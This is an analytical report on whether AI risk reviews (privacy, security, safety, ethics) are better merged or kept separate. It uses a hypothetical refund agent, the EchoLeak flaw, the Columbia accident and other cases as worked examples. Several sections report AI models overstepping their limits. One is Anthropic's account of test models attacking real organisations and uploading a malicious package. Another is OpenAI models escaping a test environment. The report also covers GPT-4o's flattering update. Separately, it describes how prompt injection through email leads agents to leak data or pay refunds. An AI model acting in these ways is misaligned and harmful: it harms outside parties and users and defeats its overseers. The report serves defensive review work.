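The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, mostly combines assessments into one process. It is voluntary and, as Irigoyen and colleagues explain, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first sets its rules and roles, then works out the system's context, measures the risks and deals with them. NIST advises organisations to handle AI risks alongside other risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy, and warns that treating each desirable quality of a system individually will not make the system trustworthy. Yet the measure function still has separate items for safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST also asks for assessors who did not build the system, and it lets each organisation decide who can stop a release.

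ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI policy, roles, objectives and continual improvement, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. Its structure matches that of ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, so a company can cover both standards in the same internal audits and management meetings. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk assessment and impact assessment as separate steps, and the results of the impact assessment feed into the risk assessment.

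ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard, gives guidance on that second step and on how to fit it into the wider process. It combines the analysis of effects on people, but a security team would still need its own threat model. Neither ISO standard transfers a data protection officer's legal duties to anyone else.

Canada's federal questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, goes furthest in merging intake and triage. Irigoyen and colleagues list privacy, bias, data sources, the system's logic and human fallbacks among its subjects, but the answers produce a single impact level for the whole system. The department responsible must publish the results.

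The assessment does not replace specialist analysis, because other government policies impose separate privacy and security obligations on departments. It does concentrate responsibility, since the senior official in charge of the programme must ensure that the department completes it. Systems at the top two levels also need approval from the head of the department or from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. These requirements allow the result to influence the decision, but they do not prove that it changes any decisions.

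### The retailer's documents

If the retailer adds the credit feature after the new rules take effect, its duties depend on whether it is a provider as well as a deployer. If it buys an agent designed to assess credit, the vendor is the provider and must do the Article 9 work. If the retailer builds the agent for its own use, it must do that work itself. The same applies if it buys an ordinary refund agent and later gives it the credit task, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk. The refund agent's vendor must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

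The retailer and its vendor would between them need the following documents:

| Document | Who is responsible | What it can share | What must stay distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Retailer, as controller | Description of the agent, data flows, affected customers and safeguards | Necessity and proportionality of the data processing |
| Data protection officer's advice, if there is an officer | The officer | The same facts and test results | The officer's own conclusion |
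| FRIA | Retailer, as deployer | Relevant parts of the DPIA, and the vendor's information about risks | Period and frequency of use, human oversight, plans for dealing with harm, and notice to the authority |
| Article 9 risk management records | Vendor, or the retailer if it is the provider | Procedures and tests from other risk management that EU law requires | The provider's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
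| Security assessment | Retailer for its own data processing, provider for the AI system | Threat model and penetration test results, which can inform all the other documents | Each party's responsibility for the parts it controls |

The retailer could keep these in one file that opens with a shared description of the agent. If it later let the agent read chat messages as well as email, it could update the description once. It would then have to check whether the change affected the DPIA and the FRIA, and tell the vendor if the agent was no longer working as the vendor had intended.

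## Which risks do separate reviews miss?

The retailer could complete every document in that file and still overlook a danger that falls between them. A cross-domain risk is a problem that arises from a combination of issues belonging to different review fields. People who want to merge reviews rely heavily on such risks, and their argument has three premises:

1. Some harms arise only when several features of a system combine.
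2. Specialists can each examine one feature, find it acceptable and approve it.
3. Nobody is responsible for examining the whole system.

If all three hold, separate reviews will sometimes approve a dangerous system even when every reviewer has done competent work. The organisation could merge the reviews, or it could leave the specialists where they are and make one person responsible for the whole system.

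### Three features that look harmless alone

Separate reviews could miss that the retailer's refund agent is exposed to indirect prompt injection. A stranger's email could make the agent look up someone else's order and pay the refund to the stranger. This risk comes from a combination of three features that reviewers might each accept. A security reviewer may accept the open inbox because every shop has one. A privacy reviewer may accept the access to records because the agent cannot settle a refund without seeing the order. A safety reviewer may accept the payments because each one is small.

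Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this pattern into a rule for designers. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with outsiders. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the attack, so the retailer could let the agent read email and look up orders but have an employee approve each refund.

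This example supports the premise about combinations better than the premise about specialists. A competent security reviewer would follow a hostile email through the whole refund process, so might find the danger without help from another field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not built for agents, which can take harmful actions because of bad instructions, hostile input or errors that accumulate over many steps. That is a reason to improve security reviews, but not necessarily to merge them with other reviews.

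A security reviewer would be less likely to notice a problem that a security fix creates in another field. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that rejects suspicious emails, and the filter also rejects many honest complaints written in imperfect English. The security reviewer confirms that the filter stops attacks. The ethics reviewer tested the agent for unfair refusals before the filter existed. Both reports were accurate when written, but some customers now can't get refunds.

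### Isolated reviews in US defence

The US Department of Defense has separate processes for testing performance, evaluating safety, authorising cybersecurity and reviewing ethics. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that these processes "traditionally operate in isolation" and that AI systems often expose weaknesses that span several of them. Most of these researchers work in the department's AI office, so they know the reviews first-hand.

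A robot that undergoes separate security and safety reviews illustrates the problem. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and do not consider whether altered images could confuse the AI. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not realise that such images could make it move dangerously. The robot passes both reviews but remains vulnerable to altered images.

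Kapusta and colleagues also say that reviewers from different fields use different terms. Cybersecurity specialists speak of threats and exploits and measure risk with vulnerability scans and penetration tests, while safety engineers speak of hazards and mishaps and use a matrix to decide which risks to accept. Ethics and legal offices may concentrate on bias or on compliance with the department's directive on autonomous weapons, without using either group's measures of risk. Even "AI" and "model" can mean different things to different offices. Developers may also lose time repeating tests or writing several slightly different reports for parallel offices.

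Khlaaf finds a similar confusion over the word "safety". Some AI researchers call a system safe if it does what people intended, but in safety engineering, a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe. If the retailer wants its agent to refuse doubtful claims quickly, an AI researcher could call the agent safe for doing so, while a safety engineer could worry about the honest customers it turns away.

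The evidence for all this is thin. The robot is hypothetical, and the research that Kapusta and colleagues cite for it concerns attacks that use altered images against AI, not failures of review. They do not report a real system that passed its separate reviews and then failed, count the risks that reviewers missed, or measure the delays. Their description of the department's organisation deserves some weight because of where they work. Their claim that working in isolation causes reviewers to miss vulnerabilities is plausible, but they do not test it.

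Under their framework, developers would build an assurance case, which resembles the safety cases that OpenAI hopes to produce. The case's main claim is that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. Safety, security and ethics specialists can supply evidence from their existing work, and the framework does not replace any current process or prescribe who does what. It therefore combines the argument for releasing a system but does not merge the reviews, and the specialists keep responsibility for the analysis.

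A shared vocabulary would be a smaller step. Cisco argues that existing frameworks each cover only part of AI risk, although attackers often combine technical exploits with harmful content. It supports this with a table comparing frameworks on seven points, and only Cisco's own fully covers them all. Cisco scored the frameworks itself, so the table is weak evidence for its own. The table also doesn't show whether teams that adopt a common vocabulary catch more problems.

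### Audits of the connections between components

A larger body of work concerns failures that arise where the parts of a system meet. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the review of 58 documents on AI audits, cites as its motivation the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. It attributes the crashes largely to integration failures: Boeing updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter the software's errors.

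The review sorts audits by where in a system they look for such failures:

| Site of integration | What the auditor examines | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Between components | How data, model, output and user interface fit together | The order database writes dates in a format that the model misreads |
| Between system and environment | How the AI fits the people and organisation around it | Staff approve refunds without reading the agent's reasons |
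| Between several AI systems | How one AI affects another | The vendor updates the LLM, and the agent's refund decisions change |

The 58 documents rarely address integration in any depth. They most often assess qualities such as technical performance and transparency. The review found three qualities specific to integration (compatibility between the parts, completeness, and clear authority over decisions), and each appeared in about a tenth of the documents or fewer. Some auditors measured only a model's accuracy and presented the result as an assessment of the whole system.

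Most of the audits also fall short of the standards in industries such as aviation. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Most of the audits have no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving outside vendors, so auditors may be unable to see how a purchased model works. Auditors who examined general-purpose AI usually separated the risks of the underlying model from the risks of its use, and rarely traced a problem from one to the other.

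These findings concern the integration of components, not of review teams. A single merged team could test the model, the database and the payment system only separately, while four separate teams could each test the complete agent. The review therefore supports testing whole systems, but it does not compare merged reviews with separate ones. It also does not assess whether each audit achieved its aims, so it cannot show which audits found more problems.

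Nearly two-thirds of the documents describe several kinds of people sharing the work, with an average of three roles per document. In one audit of a radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist spent hours together reading every case that the AI got wrong. Such cooperation can reveal what neither would notice alone, but the documents often leave unclear who leads the audit and who is responsible for its result. This should worry supporters of joint teams, because bringing experts together does not automatically make anyone responsible for the whole system.

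### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's email and files. They named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read that email, gather confidential information and leak it to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft completed its fix in May, before Aim published the flaw in June, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

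EchoLeak needed the same three ingredients as the attack on the refund agent: hostile input, access to private data and a way to send data out. Microsoft had defended several points along this path with a filter for hidden instructions, another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction on which websites the answers could contact. Each safeguard was reasonable, but the attack got past all of them in turn.

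A thorough security review was the most likely way to catch EchoLeak, because security specialists already knew the pattern. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, which combined a hostile email, automatic retrieval of private data and a link that the user had to click. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the new flaw an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The reviewers did not need privacy or ethics expertise to know that the combination was dangerous.

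Privacy specialists were examining Copilot at about the same time. Two Dutch organisations that assess technology for government and education published a DPIA of Copilot in December 2024 that raised four high risks (de Ranitz, *Microsoft Update*). Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) later reported two medium and nine low risks. A DPIA can establish how much data Copilot can reach, and therefore how much a leak could expose. Discovering that an attacker could defeat the safeguards was a different task, which took Aim's researchers about three months of work on the product (Goldman, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). A merged team would have needed the same skills and a similar amount of time.

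Merging reviews might have helped more with the repair. Microsoft took five months, which Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss considered very slow. It attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that one reason for the delay was the time it took to involve the right Microsoft teams and teach them about the flaw. His account is the best evidence in the case that divisions between teams did harm, though it comes from one outsider, and the teams may have been product engineers instead of reviewers from different fields. A single contact with authority over all the teams could have addressed the delay without merging any analysis.

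A broader review could also have challenged Copilot's design. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from outsiders separate from a user's internal documents, though they acknowledge that Copilot would then ignore some relevant information. Weighing that loss of usefulness against security requires someone who considers the whole product and has enough influence to change it.

EchoLeak also shows that a shared risk scale has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database listed it at 7.5. If security experts can disagree that much about one flaw, a merged team should not expect a shared scale to settle disagreements between security and ethics.

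### Anthropic's test environments

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 more clearly combined issues from different fields. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models' hacking abilities with exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and some models attacked real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" with the outside company that built the exercises. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, then found a fourth in August among runs that its first search had missed.

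A security specialist could have prevented all four incidents with a simple check before each test that the environment was isolated. Anthropic wrote in September that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Live monitoring could also have caught the problem sooner.

But the open connection would have mattered much less if every model had stopped when it reached a real system. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, after concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In later experiments, Anthropic made it clearer to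 Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, but the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

A safety reviewer might have found this tendency before the tests. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both behaviours and described them in its published model reports. But it did not foresee the incidents from its pre-release tests, because it had never run an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

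The danger therefore came from both a network fault and a fault in the models' behaviour, which different specialists would normally investigate. A joint team might have been more likely to ask what a reckless model would do if its isolation failed. Joint analysis also helped after the incidents. If Anthropic had treated them purely as a security matter, it could have closed the connection without studying the behaviour that made it so dangerous.

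Even if Anthropic had merged its own reviews, it might not have caught the fault in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026, for which the company temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers. The drive overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies, and a merged team with the same scope would have overlooked them too. The most important division was between Anthropic and its partner, neither of which noticed that the connection was open.

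Anthropic's changes did not require merging the reviews either. It now asks partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model which systems it may attack, and to monitor each run live. It also asks them to check that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target is more likely to look for another. This last check connects test design to the security of outsiders' computers, but partners can do it without changing who reviews what.

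### Could specialists simply talk to one another?

Opponents of merging can accept that cross-domain risks exist and still prefer separate reviews. On this view, separate reviews lack coordination, so each specialist needs to know what the others have assumed, and someone needs to look for combinations of risks.

The retailer could begin with one diagram showing everything that enters the refund agent and everything the agent can reach or do. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* describes auditors who use similar diagrams to map how people interact with a system. It also cites research that maps AI supply chains and links each component to whoever is responsible for it. Such a map would show the retailer that its vendor controls the underlying LLM and that an update to the LLM could change the agent's behaviour.

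Khlaaf proposes adding an operational design domain, a shared description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. The term comes from the development of self-driving cars. The retailer's might specify emails in English, purchases from the past year and refunds of up to £50. All four reviewers would then assess the same system. If the product team later raised the limit to £500, everyone could see that the agent had moved outside the conditions they approved.

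Reviewers could also record what their approvals depend on. The privacy reviewer might approve access to customer records on the condition that the agent never sends them to anyone but the customer. The security reviewer would then know to test that condition with a hostile email. Similarly, if the ethics reviewer's approval applied only to the agent without a filter, adding the suspicious-email filter would trigger another test for unfair refusals.

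A simple rule can automate some of this work. The retailer could put Meta's three properties on its intake form and look more closely at any agent that has all three. A common list of separate risks, such as Microsoft's catalogue, would be less useful unless it also recorded dangerous combinations. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person supervising an agent may approve a warning without thinking. The rule would also miss the unfair email filter, because it covers only one kind of combination.

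Liaison therefore works best for combinations that people already know to look for. A joint team has a better chance of noticing an unfamiliar one, because a security specialist and an ethics specialist who watch the same test can react to each other's observations. EchoLeak and the Anthropic incidents don't show how large this advantage is, since both are failures that came to light and we can't compare either with a company that organised its reviews differently.

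Liaison also fails if nobody has the time or authority to do it. A diagram soon goes out of date, and a busy specialist may not read three other reports. The retailer would need to name one person who keeps the diagram current, reads all four reviews before release and can send any of them back.

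## What can be lost when reviews are merged?

If one person already reads all four reviews of the refund agent, the retailer could save money by letting that person's team do the reviews as well. Critics expect a merger like this to dilute each field's expertise, a complaint that is also common in environmental assessment. The complaint covers four mechanisms, which can happen separately and need different remedies:

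1. Generalists replace specialists. A generalist with a checklist confirms that the agent has a filter for hidden instructions. A penetration tester would have tried to get past it.
2. A field loses its blocking power. The privacy reviewer used to be able to refuse to sign, but now only advises the head of a merged team, who has a launch date to meet.
3. One combined score hides a severe problem. The security reviewer finds a way to drain the refund budget, but the executive who approves the release sees only an overall rating of "low".
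4. The easiest field to measure takes most of the attention. Security testers can report that 3 of 200 attacks succeeded, while an ethics reviewer may only be able to say that the agent seems curt with distressed customers. A team with one budget may gradually run more attacks and read fewer conversations.

Reviewers find fewer problems without specialists. They have less influence on the decision if they lose the power to block it or if a severe score is obscured, even if they still find every problem. A bias towards whatever is easy to measure can reduce both detection and influence.

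All four can also happen without a merger, since a company can staff separate reviews with generalists or ignore the reviewers' advice. A merger makes them more likely because the fields then share a budget, a manager and a report.

### How a combined score hides a severe problem

Suppose reviewers from four fields each rate the refund agent from 1 (negligible risk) to 5 (severe risk). The security reviewer gives it a 5 because a hostile email can trigger refunds, and the other three give it a 1, so its average is 2. An agent with a mild problem in every field, rated 2 by all four reviewers, has the same average. Using the highest score instead would distinguish the two agents, giving the refund agent a 5 and the other a 2.

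The more fields a company merges, the more averaging hides a high risk score in one of them. If one field gives a 5 and the rest give a 1, the average across *n* fields is 1 + 4/*n*, which is 2 for four fields but only about 1.4 for nine. Adding low-scoring fields therefore makes the agent look safer.

Giving some fields more weight only partly helps. If security has a weight of *w* and the weights add up to 1, the agent's average is 5*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 4*w*. Security would need a weight of at least 0.75 for its 5 to raise the average to 4. The other three fields would then share the remaining 0.25, so a lone 5 in any of them could not raise the average above 2.

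Other rules avoid the fault, but each has a cost:

| Rule | Scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 | Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 | Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 | Low scores cancel out a severe one |
| Highest score | 5 | 2 | 3 | Ignores every field but the worst |
| Hold the release if any field gives 4 or more | Hold | Release | Release | Misses several moderate risks that add up |
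| Hold if any field gives 4 or more, or if the total is at least 12 | Hold | Release | Hold | Holds more releases, and someone must justify both limits |
| Show all four scores without combining them | Executive decides | Executive decides | Executive decides | Takes more of the executive's time, and the results may be inconsistent |

Under all the rules that let one field stop a release, a mistake in one field can stop a harmless system. Suppose each field wrongly rates a harmless system 4 or 5 in 5% of cases, and that these errors are independent. The company would then hold back about 19% of its harmless systems with four fields (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 37% with nine.

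The retailer has few systems to review, so it could set a limit for each field and show the executive all four scores. A company with thousands of systems needs a way to order its queue. It could rank them by their highest score and break ties with the next highest, so that a system rated 5, 4, 1 and 1 comes before one rated 5, 1, 1 and 1. But no rule can correct a wrong score. If a generalist misses the hostile email and rates security 1, the highest score is 1 too.

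People also adapt to the rule. If a single 5 stops a release, product managers have a reason to press for a 4. The company will also need a way to grant exceptions, and these can become routine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on its list of critical items for the Space Shuttle. NASA put 4,222 of them (78%) in the gravest category, in which a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. A top rating that applies to so many hazards gives managers little help in deciding which ones to worry about. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222, which let the shuttle fly with parts that NASA could not redesign or replace. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

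### NASA's safety organisation

The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA had given the Shuttle Program authority over the schedule, the budget, safety, the technical requirements and any waivers to them. Safety staff depended largely on the program for funding, and the program decided how much safety work to buy from them. One official advised the program on safety and also represented the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters at important reviews, so he had to independently assess work he was responsible for. During the flight, safety staff sat on the teams that discussed the foam strike, but they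 were "largely silent".

The main losses were independence and the power to block a launch. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The Board did not think this was a perfect solution but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt preparations.

NASA also lost much of the expertise needed to estimate damage from debris, although the function stayed on the organisation chart. A Boeing team in California had been responsible for these estimates until Boeing moved the work to Houston. In October 2002 the program predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first for which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used a model called Crater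 on debris 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for, and nobody asked the California team for help.

The engineers' conclusions then lost their caveats as they were passed up to management. A slide for managers had a reassuring title about the test data, and the fact that the debris was far larger than anything in the tests appeared only in its last lines. The damage briefing took 40 minutes at one level and became a three-minute item at the next. An executive who sees only an average score of 2 is in much the same position as those managers.

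Yet the Board also criticised NASA for too little integration. Since 2001 the program had required Boeing to analyse hazards only to the shuttle's subsystems, not to the shuttle as a whole, and nobody in the program's management was responsible for a combined assessment. The Board therefore recommended a technical authority that would analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. An AI company could likewise have specialists analyse a system together, while keeping their budget and their right to object independent of the product team.

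The Board's comparisons with other organisations are weaker evidence. The US Navy, which separates technical authority from program management, had run its nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force rockets that an independent body checked before launch failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. But the Board picked organisations with good safety records, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways.

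The finding about independence is more convincing because it did not depend on hindsight. Reviewers had told NASA in 1986, 1990 and 1999 that its safety staff were not independent enough. After the first warning, NASA created a safety office at headquarters but did not give the office's head direct authority over safety work elsewhere.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

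OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The company scored the model on sets of test questions and checked it for safety. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions and behaviour. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. It had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

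The scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update because of these doubts alone. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting its automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. On that reading, measurable evidence outweighed expert judgement, and the experts had no blocking power. But OpenAI had kept its experts in the review rather than replacing them with generalists, and they noticed that something was wrong, even if they could not say what.

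The case also does not show that merging caused the failure. OpenAI does not mention any merger of its reviews before the launch, and one of its explanations suggests that more integration might have helped. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, so a specialist who examined each one alone could have approved them all. One change rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

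OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. This gives the testers' doubts more weight but will also delay some harmless updates. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how much weight such doubts deserve.

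### Meta's chatbot rules

Involving several teams in a review does not guarantee that any of them will stop a bad decision. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out acceptable behaviour for its chatbots. The document allowed them to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* recounts. It also allowed them to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules.

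Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. A spokesman called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company removed them after Reuters asked about them. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, the reporter, said Meta also maintained that senior staff had never intended to authorise such conversations. He replied that the wording was clear and that Meta had used the document to train its model.

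If Meta is right that the passages were a mistake, several functions approved a document despite a mistake that any of them should have recognised. The reviewers may each have read only the parts that concerned their own field, or assumed that a colleague had checked the rest. Or some may have read the passages and accepted them. The case is evidence against relying on the number of signatures, but because public accounts do not explain how the approvals worked, it is not evidence for either merged or separate reviews.

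Some of Meta's safety staff had raised related concerns more than a year earlier. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, which became public in January 2026. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Meta's global head of safety agreed. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

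The attorney general alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta says the state has chosen documents selectively to create a false picture. Its spokesman pointed to messages in which Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. The documents cited in the filing include no messages written by Zuckerberg.

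If the state's account is correct, Meta's specialists detected a serious problem but lacked the authority to prevent it. More specialists, or a better way of combining their reports, would not have given them that authority. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it built a new version.

### What happened when companies reorganised their specialists

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or moved its safety teams. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* traces the changes back to May 2024, when the company dissolved Superalignment, a research team to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In early 2026 the company disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, and moved its seven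 employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

These changes may have weakened the company's expertise, but they are only indirect evidence about release reviews, because neither team's main job was to check products before launch. Superalignment did long-term research, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission.

OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 is more directly relevant to reviews. The company put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. But critics said that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product than a separate one.

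The disputed change to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, came at the end of that month. The *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagree more about what to call the new arrangement than about what it is. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson describes separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to the head of safety. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration" between research, safety and security, and model development.

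The new arrangement could help if the analysts now work beside the engineers and can change a model while that is still easy. TNW points out that warnings can pile up unread in a central team. But specialists inside product teams may find it harder to object, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a risk that spans several specialties.

Events around the time of the change do not strongly support either side. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face weeks before the reported split, so the older structure did not prevent that failure. In early August, after the reported split, OpenAI slowed work on a model because of its cyber capabilities, so the company could evidently still restrain itself. However, it has not disclosed who made that decision or whether the Preparedness team's former structure would have led to it sooner.

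Meta's cuts to its risk organisation in October 2025 are a more direct example of specialists losing their jobs as reviews change. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo describing a move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process. Without detection rates from Meta, outsiders cannot tell what effect the cuts had.

### Freeing specialists for harder cases

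Those who merge and automate reviews reply that specialists should not do routine work. In the same memo, Protti wrote that technology could handle many routine decisions and free Meta's teams for the most complex ones, according to Futurism's *Risky Business*. Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP that the company was automating questions that do not need a "nuanced discussion". For example, a specialist adds little by restating a requirement that every product delete a certain kind of data after 30 days.

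This approach can give specialists more time for each project they review. Suppose a company's specialists have 1,000 hours a month to review 1,000 projects, or one hour for each. If software reviews 900 of them, the specialists can spend ten hours on each of the remaining 100. They might use the time to attack a refund agent thoroughly instead of reading the team's description of it.

But the company may also decide it needs fewer specialists. If it cuts their hours by half, each complex project gets five hours, which is still a large improvement. If it cuts them by 90%, each gets one hour, as before. And if 9 of the 900 supposedly routine projects contain a serious problem, those 9 go from an hour of a specialist's attention to none.

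The benefit also depends on who decides whether a project is complex. Meta left this decision largely to its product teams, according to documents that NPR obtained. The company judges those teams partly by how quickly they launch products. Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, accepted that automation could streamline the reviews but warned that quality would suffer if the company pushed it too far.

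Meta could address much of this criticism by publishing how many hours its specialists spent on each complex project before and after the cuts. If the hours rose, specialists gained time for harder work. Otherwise, the company saved money without giving them that time.

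## Do several specialists find more than one general review?

Extra specialist hours are worthwhile only if the specialists find problems that other reviewers would miss. A simple probability model shows when four separate reviews should find more problems than one shared process, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

### A problem in one field

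Suppose a hidden instruction in an email can make the retailer's agent pay a refund, and the security reviewer has a 0.8 probability of finding this flaw. The privacy, ethics and safety reviewers each have a probability of 0.1, because they are looking for other things.

It is easiest to start with the probability that everyone misses the flaw. The security reviewer misses it with a probability of 0.2, and each of the others with a probability of 0.9. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one reviewer makes a miss by another no more likely, these probabilities multiply: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.146. At least one reviewer therefore finds the flaw with a probability of 0.854. For *n* reviewers with detection rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

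P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ)

With a shared intake, a single sort decides which specialists review the agent. The sort's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real problems that it flags. If a specialist who reviews the agent finds the problem with probability *d*, the overall probability of detection is *s* × *d*. For example, if *s* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.8, the probability of detection is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

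The shared intake does worse here for two reasons. First, the sort misses a tenth of the problems. Even if all four reviewers saw every flagged case, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.854 = 0.77. Second, it sends the case only to the security reviewer, so the other three lose their small chance of noticing the flaw.

A good intake form could make up some of the difference by giving the security reviewer more information about the agent. But to match 0.854, it would have to raise the reviewer's detection rate to about 0.95 (0.854 ÷ 0.9), so that the reviewer missed one flaw in twenty instead of one in five. A form probably wouldn't improve detection that much.

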